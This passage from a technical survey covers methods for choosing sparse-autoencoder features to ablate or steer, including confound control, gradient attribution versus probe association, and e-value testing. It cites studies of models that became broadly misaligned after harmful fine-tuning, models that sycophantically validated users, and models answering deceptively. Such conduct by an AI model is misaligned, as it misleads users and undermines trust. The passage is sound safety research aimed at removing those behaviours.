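Many biologists instead remove the batch effects first, then analyze the corrected data as if it had never had any. The simplest method subtracts each batch's average. With the 90–10 split above, this also shrinks a real difference between target and control prompts to 36% of its true size, because each source's average partly reflects its mix of target and control prompts. ComBat, a popular program, estimates a shift and a scale for each gene in each batch and stabilizes these estimates using data from other genes. It can also preserve the difference between the groups under study while removing the batch effects.

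But preserving the difference can make later tests report false differences far too often. In the 90–10 example, an ordinary test on the cleaned data would treat the 200 prompts as fully informative, although they carry only as much information as 72. It would report a false difference about 24% of the time at the 5% level. Nygaard and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which the treatments were very unevenly spread over 17 batches. After ComBat, 2,011 genes differed significantly, compared with only 11 when the regression included batch terms. In a more balanced experiment, the numbers were 1,003 and 377.

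Sparsity is another reason not to subtract each source's average from the activations. The subtraction turns zeros into nonzero numbers, so the table no longer shows where a feature fired. Keeping the original activations and including source as a variable in the regression avoids both problems.

That requires knowing the sources. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) is for cases where the researcher doesn't know what the batches are. In the notation used here, the model given in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression* becomes

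$$z_{ij} = \mu_i + \beta_i g_j + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \gamma_{\ell i} h_{\ell j} + e_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is feature $i$'s activation on prompt $j$, $\mu_i$ is its baseline, and $g_j$ is 1 for target prompts and 0 for control prompts. The $h_{\ell j}$ are hidden variables, such as an author's style, that affect many features at once. The method estimates them from patterns that many features have in common and that the label does not explain, and then includes them in the regression. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, used it to find 27 such variables in data on stem cells. After they removed these, the samples no longer grouped by scanning date. They warn that SVA and similar methods still depend on a well-balanced design.

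Negative controls are a more direct check. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* (2017) explains that in genomics, these are genes that researchers assume in advance the treatment doesn't affect. If these genes differ between the groups anyway, something other than the treatment must differ too, and researchers can use the pattern of differences to estimate it. A study of harmful biology knowledge might use features for page layout, month names or quotation marks as controls. If a large share of them pass the corrected test, the other features' p-values are poor evidence about the behavior.

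A researcher can also compare two control sets from different sources, such as harmless papers and encyclopedia articles. Features that differ between them respond to the source, so they are suspect if they also top the target list. Carlson's recommended check, splitting subjects at random, can't reveal this problem because both halves contain the same mix of sources.

### Independently built prompt sets

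These adjustments will remove a confound that nobody thought of only by luck. The best protection is to repeat the selection on prompts that someone else wrote, using different templates and sources, and keep only the features selected both times. Suppose that quirks of assembly make 500 of 24,576 features differ in each collection. If the quirks are unrelated, only about 10 features will be on both lists by chance. The overlap would probably be much larger if both collections came from the same author or website.

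Testing on a random held-out part of one prompt collection does not expose spurious differences that run through the whole collection. The "keys" effect appeared in all five GPT-2 runs because the same program wrote all the prompts. Schuler and Schuler make a similar point about their validation set, which came from the same studies as their test set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* applies a much stricter check, using separate templates and words to select features, validate them, test them and confirm the result.

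Replication across prompt collections works better for confirming a shortlist of features than for searching a whole dictionary. If each of five collections counts as one observation, and a feature is more active on the target prompts in all five, the two-sided p-value is 0.06. That is too large to pass a correction for thousands of tests, but it is useful evidence about a feature that already has a tiny p-value within each collection.

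### Adjusting away the behavior

An adjustment can also remove the difference the researcher is looking for. Jaffe and colleagues demonstrated this with a gene on the Y chromosome that was over 256 times as active in cell lines from males as in those from females. When they set SVA to preserve only the effect of the treatment, it treated the sex difference, which affects many genes, as a hidden batch effect and removed it. The difference remained when they included sex among the effects to preserve.

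Oytam and colleagues found signs that ComBat can remove too much variance. It removed 48% of the variance from a dataset with clear batch effects, and 49% from another where a statistical test showed little sign of them. They were promoting a competing program, which removed 17% from the second dataset at its usual setting. Nobody knows how much of the removed variance was real biology.

For unlearning, topic is the hardest prompt property to control for. Comparing hazardous virology with harmless virology drops features for viruses in general from the list of features to edit, which protects ordinary biology. But if those general features hold much of the model's hazardous knowledge, editing only the remaining features will leave that knowledge in place. The right control set depends on what the edit should spare. It should match on virology if the model must stay useful to medical students,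 but only on genre, format and length if losing the whole subject is acceptable.

Adjusting for a cause of the behavior can hide that cause. If a model gives in more often when the user sounds confident, matching the prompts on the user's tone hides the feature that detects confidence, which may be the best one to edit. Comparing completions of the same prompt has the same drawback, since the user's tone is identical in all of them. This comparison can find features that distinguish giving in from holding firm once the answer has begun, but it will mostly miss whatever in the prompt made the model likely to give in.

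The word "keys" is a confound if you want to know what GPT-2's failures have in common, but it is also the best clue in the data to why the model fails on those 45 prompts. Blocking by object would have removed that clue.

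## Why a strong association need not mean a strong effect when edited

The "keys" feature had the strongest association with GPT-2's failures, but ablating it did not reduce them. According to Guo and colleagues, this can happen because data on when a feature is active do not show how an edit would change the model's output. An edit changes the activations in ways that ordinary prompts don't. Anyone with the model's weights can directly compute how the output would respond, at least to small edits, and use that to choose features.

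### Attribution

Let $H$ be the model's activations at every token of a prompt, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. An edit adds $\Delta(H)$ to the activations, so its effect on that prompt is $F(H + \Delta(H)) - F(H)$. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution estimates it from the gradient instead, as if the output changed in a straight line:

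$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\bigr],$$

where the average is over prompts. Zero-ablating feature $i$ subtracts $f_i(x_t)\,d_i$ at each token $t$, which gives

$$\alpha_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} F\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inner bracket is how much the output changes per unit along the feature's direction at that token. If a feature fires once, at strength 5, and the log-probability rises by 0.02 per unit along its direction, ablating the feature should lower the log-probability by about 0.1. One backward pass through the model, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient at every token, which can then be used to compute the attributions of all features on that prompt.

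A feature that fires strongly has no attribution if the output is insensitive to it, and a feature that never fires has none even if the output is sensitive to it. The sign also matters, because an editor who wants to make an answer less likely needs features with negative $\alpha_i$.

### What activations cannot reveal

Guo and colleagues give an example with two activations that are always equal, so every prompt produces $(X, X)$, where $X$ varies between prompts. The model's output is $F(x) = x_2$, which ignores the first activation. A researcher who regresses the output on the first activation finds a perfect fit with a slope of 1, and predicts that adding 1 to that activation will raise the output by 1. But the edit is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the real effect is 0.

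Suppose two features have equal activations, $x_1 = x_2$, on every prompt, and an edit raises $x_1$ by 1 while leaving $x_2$ unchanged. The edit would raise the output by 1 if the output were $x_1$, but lower it by 3 if the output were $4x_2 - 3x_1$. The two formulas agree on every unedited prompt, so more prompts of the same kind would not show which one is correct. SAE features that often fire together, such as those produced by splitting, come close to this situation.

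The general result has the same structure. Let $V$ contain all the directions in which activations differ between prompts, let $x_1$ now be the activations on one of the prompts, and let $\zeta$ be any vector perpendicular to $V$. Define a second response function

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

On every prompt, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two functions give the same output, and so the same correlations, p-values and probe coefficients. But the attribution of the average edit $\bar u$ changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \bar u \cdot \zeta$. If $\bar u$ lies even partly outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this attribution any value, positive or negative. Without further assumptions about the model, the data don't determine even the sign of the edit's effect.

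The condition clearly holds in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in a group. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten directions, while the activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries per token. Typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. This percentage is partly a result of the small groups of similar prompts, since a larger and more varied collection would cover more directions. The proof also shows only that association can mislead, not how often it does.

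### Three sources of error

To measure the gap, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the activations along a feature's direction at the last token. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average change that an edit makes there gives a predicted effect, $\rho$. They prove that its difference from the attribution has exactly three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

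The table gives an example of each part in isolation.

| Part | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction $\rho$ | Attribution $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, $s$ | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable, $c$ | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit and sensitivity vary together, $e$ | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

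In the curvature example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The probe measures the first slope because it compares one prompt with another. An edit starts from a single prompt and moves away from it, so its initial effect follows the curve's slope. Guo and colleagues call this part of the gap between association and effect the Stein residual.

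The omitted-variable part arises when the activations that accompany a feature differ from those that the edit changes. The accompanying activations may belong to another feature, as in the two-activation example, or to another token. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a feature that is never active there, even if the feature has an effect earlier in the prompt. This is common for sparse features. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, 29% to 37% of the features examined had a probe prediction of practically zero but a non-negligible attribution, nearly always because they were inactive at the last token.

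The last part matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. In the example, ablation removes an activation of 2 where the output is most sensitive and does nothing elsewhere. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope doesn't account for this. The error can be especially large for rare features, whose activations vary a lot relative to their average.

The same example also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to be right, but the attribution is twice the true effect because the curve flattens as the activation shrinks. Attribution describes the effect of the first small change in activation, so we have to test whether it also predicts the effect of the full edit.

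### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, adding two numbers, and completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to". They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for most of the evaluation.

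For the features with the steepest probe slopes, the slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large as estimates of the effect of a small steering edit. Attribution was almost exact for these edits. In all 380 combinations of feature and task, it had the right sign and was closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope was.

The researchers then ablated single features and compared the results with both predictions. They also used several rules to choose sets of up to ten features, ablated each set on held-out prompts, and measured how much the answer's log-probability changed, in standard deviations for the task.

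| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Effect of set chosen by attribution | Effect of set chosen by probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.467 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.511 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.165 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.310 | 0.001 |

The probe appears to do worse than chance because it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. The figures therefore don't mean that a feature with a positive slope usually has a negative effect. Averaging the activations over all prompt tokens reduced the share of zero predictions to 2% or less. But the averaged probes still predicted effects that were too large, and on the three larger models they gave the opposite sign to the attribution at least as often as the last-token probe did.

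The comparison of sets covered 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference in means in 24 of the 28. Part of the advantage over probe slope came from larger edits, since the features with the steepest slopes seem to have fired rarely on the held-out prompts. The advantage remained after the researchers divided each effect by the size of the edit.

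The result was less clear against FDFI, a method that accounts for correlations between features. It transforms the features into uncorrelated components, estimates how much each component helps to predict the output, and then divides that importance among the original features. Attribution did better than FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations but did worse on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the 95% interval for the overall difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44. FDFI uses only activations and outputs, so the proof applies to it as much as to a correlation. Its performance suggests that a good measure of association can find influential features in practice.

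One prompt, which the researchers chose to illustrate the point, shows how the ranking can go wrong. The feature whose ablation made "Turkish" a more likely answer ranked only 23rd. Ablating the top-ranked feature was an edit four times as large, but it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". The gradient closely predicted both changes.

All of these results have several limits. Completing a fact or a sum is much simpler than giving in to a user or explaining how to make a virus more transmissible. Llama-3.1-8B contributed only three of the 28 combinations, and the researchers designed the comparison of sets after seeing their other results. They also counted an effect as large whether it raised or lowered the answer's probability, so someone removing a behavior would also have to select features by the direction of their effect.

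### Large edits

Attribution becomes less reliable as edits grow. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues tested whether each score's top-ranked feature was the one with the strongest response to steering per unit of edit. With steps of one standard deviation, attribution was right in all 28, while FDFI was right in 4 and random guessing would be right in about 3. Attribution was right in 16 when the step equaled the feature's maximum activation, 10 at twice the maximum, and 5 at five times the maximum.

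Many of the edits used for unlearning are at least this large. Farrell and colleagues needed a strong negative clamp to overturn an answer to which the model gave a probability close to 1. When the probability is that high, small changes barely affect the log-probability, so an attribution for zero-ablation would probably be close to zero, and researchers would miss a feature that a stronger edit could use. In such cases, they can average the gradient over several points between the original and edited activations (integrated gradients), which takes several backward passes per prompt.

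### Attribution for unwanted behaviors

A question about a capital has one correct answer, whose log-probability can serve as $F$, but an unwanted behavior may be worded in many ways. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, handled this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing those that showed the behavior with those that did not.

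Dupre la Tour and Mossing had previously worked on a method, published by Wang and others in 2025, that compares a model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning. The method selects the features whose activations changed most, steers the model with each, and uses another language model to grade the new answers. It tests only these features because steering with every feature would take too much compute. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that features with large activation differences need not cause the behavior, so this selection may exclude the ones that do. The method also needs two closely related models.

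Their newer method needs one model. For an answer $C$, let $L$ be its loss (the negative log-probability) and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation vector $a_t$ at token $t$ of the prompt. If $\bar a$ is the average activation vector over many prompts, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\bigr).$$

This estimates how much the loss would rise if the activations' component along $d_i$ were set to its average. A positive value means that this component made the answer more likely. The researchers average it over the prompt's tokens, subtract the same quantity for an answer $C'$ without the behavior, and average over pairs of answers. If $g'_t$ is the gradient for $C'$, the difference at each token is

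$$-\bigl((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\bigr).$$

The activations on the prompt are identical for both answers, but the gradients differ, so the method can find prompt features that a comparison of activations would miss, such as one for a user's confident tone. However, the formula uses the whole activation vector's component along $d_i$ without using the SAE's encoder, so it can assign attribution to a feature even on tokens where that feature is inactive.

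Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on other subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used attribution to select 100 features for each model, based on 35 pairs of answers from the first and 148 from the second. For comparison, they also selected 100 features by the difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results.

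In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could reduce the behavior in the misaligned model or produce it in the aligned one, and the average change was larger. This is the most relevant evidence for removing a behavior, because the researchers graded sampled answers rather than the probability of a fixed word. But the two selection methods used different data as well as different formulas. Attribution compared paired answers from a single model, while the other method compared two models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the matched pairs rather than the gradients.

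The same feature had the highest attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It was also the strongest of the tested features at producing each behavior in an aligned model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because it promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it made the model aggressive and inflammatory. GPT-5 described the texts that most activate it as long political arguments. An editor choosing features by such descriptions would be unlikely to pick this one to stop a model from validating users' beliefs. Suppressing it might also change how the model writes about politics.

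### Features that detect and features that produce

Some features seem mainly to detect what is in the text, while others influence what comes next. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they first list the 20 tokens that its direction would most promote if it fed straight into the model's final layer, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If the token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

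$$P = \Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

Among 100 features scored from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both. One feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a feature with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

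The researchers then used output scores to filter features on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model answers instructions while being steered toward a given concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, including the benchmark's figures for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

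| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, benchmark's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, benchmark's own result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, benchmark's own result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the benchmark's own result. Relative to their own rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for the other methods cover all concepts. Someone who needs to control a particular concept may find that no feature for it passes the filter.

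The output score suits features that promote recognizable words. A feature that makes a model abandon a correct answer may promote no such words and still be important, so a low score is weak evidence against editing it. Detectors can also be useful as triggers for editing a different feature, as in the Refusal Clamp of Khoriaty and colleagues. Association with the target text is the right criterion for choosing these triggers.

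Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a criterion that needs no list of words. They amplify a feature and measure the change in token confidence, defined for the $k$ most likely next tokens as

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j.$$

They interpret a lower $C_k$ as greater confidence, but a more confident prediction can have a higher $C_k$. With $k = 4$, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a $C_k$ of 3.5, while four probabilities of 0.25 give 1.4. This doesn't affect which features are selected, because the method ranks them by the absolute change in $C_k$.

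Across 90 SAEs for three models, this criterion gave average steering scores of 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for the output score. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52%, but these averages imply about 30%. The researchers tested several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which tends to inflate the result. The criterion does not measure what the feature changes, so a feature that makes the model produce nonsense could score as well as one that changes its opinion.

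The study also tested whether SAEs with easily described features are better for steering. Ease of description had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with steering performance. Its correlation with how much feature selection improved steering was close to zero (−0.07). A clear description is therefore weak evidence that an edit will work.

### Sensitivity without activation

A gradient alone is also not enough to choose which features to edit. Tiwari and colleagues studied a model told to answer deceptively. They ranked its features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and by the model's average sensitivity to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features chosen in different ways.

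| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's prediction, including activation | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% |
| Model's sensitivity only | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Sensitivity alone did no better than alignment alone. Ablating a feature that is rarely active changes little, however sensitive the output is to its direction. Attribution corrects for this by multiplying sensitivity by activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction, noting that the gradient identifies features that could produce an answer, while attribution identifies those that helped produce it.

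The best set of features was chosen without information about the model's sensitivity, using only the features' activations and a probe trained to predict truth. Editing these features flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%. This counts against any general claim that associations fail to identify influential features, although the study covers only one model, one layer and one type of question.

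Ablating more features did not always help. When the researchers ablated features from both lists in order of importance, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features and then fell to 10% with all 126. The last features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and canceled part of the effect. A researcher who ignores the signs when summing attributions would not expect this drop.

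### When association works

The strongest evidence for selecting by association comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and predicted the tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pair of feature and tag by

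$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1 - \pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The best setting for $\pi_0$ was 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive then counts about as much as ten false negatives. Like a high prevalence ratio, this favors features that rarely fire on other subjects.

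The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs for each site. On several of the 11 sites, steering with these features scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, but below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the success came from the association between tags and features. The researchers call this surprising because a correlation does not generally imply a causal effect.

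The comparison with LoRA is not quite even. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas the benchmark's SAE result used one setting for all features. The LoRA score also comes from a different list of concepts. Prompting scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's tags than on the usual labels, which suggests that the tags are easier. Adding baseball to a poem is also easier than making a model stop doing something. A feature that fires only on baseball may be enough to bring the subject up, but removing the subject would also require suppressing every other feature that can bring it up.

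### What an error rate for associations covers

An FDR guarantee limits the share of selected features that are unrelated to the label, but not the share whose ablation fails to reduce the behavior. Suppose that, at an FDR of 5%, a list of 200 features contains 190 that truly differ between target and control prompts, and that ablating one in ten of those reduces the behavior. The list then has about 19 useful features, and tightening the FDR to 1% would raise this to only about 20 for a list of the same length. The useful share depends almost entirely on how often features associated with the label also reduce the behavior when ablated, and no correction for multiple testing can change that.

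Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method at the 5% level to select features from FDFI's scores. Of the 756 selected feature–task pairs they could evaluate, 208 (28%) had a zero-ablation attribution of at most 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. This is consistent with the FDR guarantee, because a feature can be useful for predicting the output and still have no effect when edited.

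The FWER, knockoffs and Stephens's local false sign rate also concern associations, not the effects of edits. Collecting more prompts may even lower the share of useful features on a list, because smaller differences become significant. A guarantee about edits requires p-values computed from edits, for instance by ablating each feature on many prompts.

### Association as a first screen

Association can still be useful for narrowing the search. Ablating each of 24,576 features on 300 prompts takes over seven million runs of the model, while testing only the 100 most promising takes 30,000. Even a weak relationship between association and effect helps if it puts more influential features on the list than chance would. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, 12 features appeared on both top-100 lists, about 20 times as many as expected by chance.

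Several methods, including CorrSteer's pruned variant, select features by association and then test the ones selected. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by the difference in prevalence between target and control prompts and keeps the top 300. It then clamps each one on held-out prompts, adds up the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities, and drops features whose total is below 0.01. This second step takes little compute, but it is lenient because any change in the output counts. In a later experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 needed stronger steering than the highest setting tested.

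Attribution scores every feature in the dictionary with one forward and one backward pass per prompt, or 300 of each in this example, so saving compute is a weaker reason to use association. But attribution requires an output with a gradient, such as the probability of a particular text. Association still has the advantage when a researcher has only stored activations, or when the behavior is measured by grading a long answer and no suitable pairs of answers exist.

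A screen based on association can also exclude the feature that matters most. A feature that is equally active on every prompt has no association with the label, but the behavior may still depend on it. A split feature may be excluded because a near-duplicate ranks above it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the top-scoring features was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks, and that features whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about as well. It suggests adding such neighbors to the list. Probe-aligned features had a weak effect in the study by Tiwari and colleagues, which is a reason to test these neighbors too before editing them.

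## Choosing the set to edit and testing the edit itself

Screening by association or attribution leaves a shortlist of perhaps 100 features, each scored individually. The editor still has to choose which of them to suppress together, then measure how the combined edit affects the unwanted behavior and the rest of the model's behavior.

### Effects that do not add up

Let $E(S)$ be the number of percentage points by which ablating the set $S$ lowers the frequency of the behavior. The interaction between two features $a$ and $b$ is

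$$I(a,b) = E(\{a,b\}) - E(\{a\}) - E(\{b\}),$$

which is zero if their separate effects simply add. The table shows two extreme cases for a model that always shows the behavior on the test prompts.

| What the behavior requires | Ablate $a$ | Ablate $b$ | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both features | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

Split features can behave like the first row. If either of two near-duplicates can sustain the behavior alone, ablating them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. In the second row, ablating one feature is enough, and ablating the other as well only adds collateral damage.

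A threshold can hide a feature's contribution even when the features' effects add. Suppose a model gives in to a user whenever its preference for doing so, measured in logits, is above zero. The preference is 2, and three features each contribute 0.8. Ablating one feature leaves 1.2 and ablating two leaves 0.4, so the answer changes only when all three are ablated. Recording the preference as well as the answer would show each feature's contribution.

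Features can also oppose one another, as the last ones did in the joint ablations by Tiwari and colleagues. The drop in flipped answers did not mean the model had broken down, because it still gave valid answers throughout and its average margin between "true" and "false" stayed between 1.7 and 2.8.

### Top-ranked features, stepwise search and learned masks

The way to choose a set from the shortlist with the least compute is to take the top $k$ features and try several values of $k$. With 300 prompts, testing every $k$ from 1 to 10 takes 3,000 runs of the model. But near-duplicates of one feature can fill the list, and the ranking doesn't account for interactions between features.

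Forward selection adds features one at a time. At each step, the researcher ablates each remaining candidate together with the features already chosen, then adds the one that reduces the behavior most. Choosing 10 features from 100 requires 955 set ablations, or 286,500 runs at 300 runs each. The method skips a feature that adds nothing to the set, but it can miss a pair in which either feature is enough to produce the behavior, because ablating only one of them has no effect.

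Backward elimination can find such pairs. The researcher starts by ablating the whole shortlist, then restores one feature at a time and ablates it again only if the behavior returns. Restoring either member of the pair brings the behavior back, so both stay in the set of features to edit. One pass over 100 candidates takes about 30,000 runs. The method works only if ablating the whole shortlist removes the behavior and leaves a functioning model. Features that oppose one another can prevent this.

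A learned mask adjusts all the features at once. Each gets a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and the edit becomes

$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_i a_i\,f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Gradient descent then minimizes the behavior plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, and the researcher ablates the features whose weights remain high. Tiwari and colleagues trained a related mask to reproduce the truth probe's output from few features. This left 30 weights above 0.5, and they ablated the top 16. That set flipped more answers than any of their other 16-feature sets. Training did not use the model's answers, so it could not account for interactions in later layers.

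A mask can keep thousands of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used masking to find the features that carry a city's country in SAEs with about 65,000 features. The masks kept 2,828 to 12,900 features, depending on the type of SAE. Only 1,167 of the 2,828 were active in at least eight of the sampled contexts, so many of the others could have mattered for only a few prompts. Getting a shorter list requires a heavier penalty and a check of how much of the effect remains.

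### Why selection overstates the effect

The feature or set that performs best on a sample of prompts usually does so partly by luck. Suppose that each of 100 candidates truly reduces the behavior's rate by 1 percentage point, and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points. The best-looking candidate will appear to reduce the rate by about 6 points, but its average effect on new prompts will be 1 point.

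*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow after such a search. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate among the candidates. For 100 candidates, this widens a 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors on each side to 3.48. Testing on fresh prompts avoids this widening, because the researcher tests only the selected set.

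*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its text to train the SAEs, 20% to select and label features, and 20% to test those features by ablation. An editor with a ready-made SAE and 1,000 graded prompts might use 400 to rank features, 300 to choose the set and the strength of the edit, and 300 for one final test. If the editor changes the edit after seeing the final result, those 300 prompts have helped select the new version, so testing it requires new prompts.

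Related prompts need to stay on the same side of the split between selection and testing. If one paraphrase of a question helps select a feature and another helps test it, the test partly repeats the selection.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half. Features that ranked high on both probe alignment and sensitivity flipped 12.2% of the held-out answers, compared with 8.5% for features chosen by probe alignment alone and 1.0% for random features. In repeated runs without this split, the first two rates were 10.5% and 5.9%. The order was the same with the split, but the gap was 3.7 points instead of 4.6. The sets also differed slightly in size, so the smaller gap may not be due to testing features on different statements from those used to select them.

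### Ablation tests that can stop at any time

Ablations of a large model take a lot of compute, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With ordinary p-values, stopping this way raises the false positive rate. If a feature has no effect, and a researcher tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

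E-values solve this problem. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance that it pays 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20.

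For ablation, let $D_t$ be 1 if removing the feature stops the behavior on prompt $t$, −1 if it causes the behavior, and 0 if nothing changes. The null hypothesis is that ablation does not reduce the behavior on average. A simple bet is

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda D_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the prompts are independent, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their product, no matter when the researcher stops. A running bet with this property is an e-process. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the winnings are multiplied by 1.5 for each prompt on which ablation stops the behavior and halved for each prompt on which ablation causes it. Eight successes and no failures give 25.6, which is enough to reject a single null hypothesis at the 5% level. The researcher may change $\lambda$ from prompt to prompt, but must choose each value before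 seeing that prompt's result.

Wang and Ramdas extend this to many features with the e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values:

1. Compute an e-value for each of the $K$ candidates.
2. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the target FDR.
4. Select the $k$ features with the largest e-values.

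With 89 candidates and a target of 5%, selecting one feature requires an e-value of at least 1,780, while selecting six requires each of them to have an e-value of at least about 297. In the simple bet above, 15 successes without a failure would be enough to reach 297.

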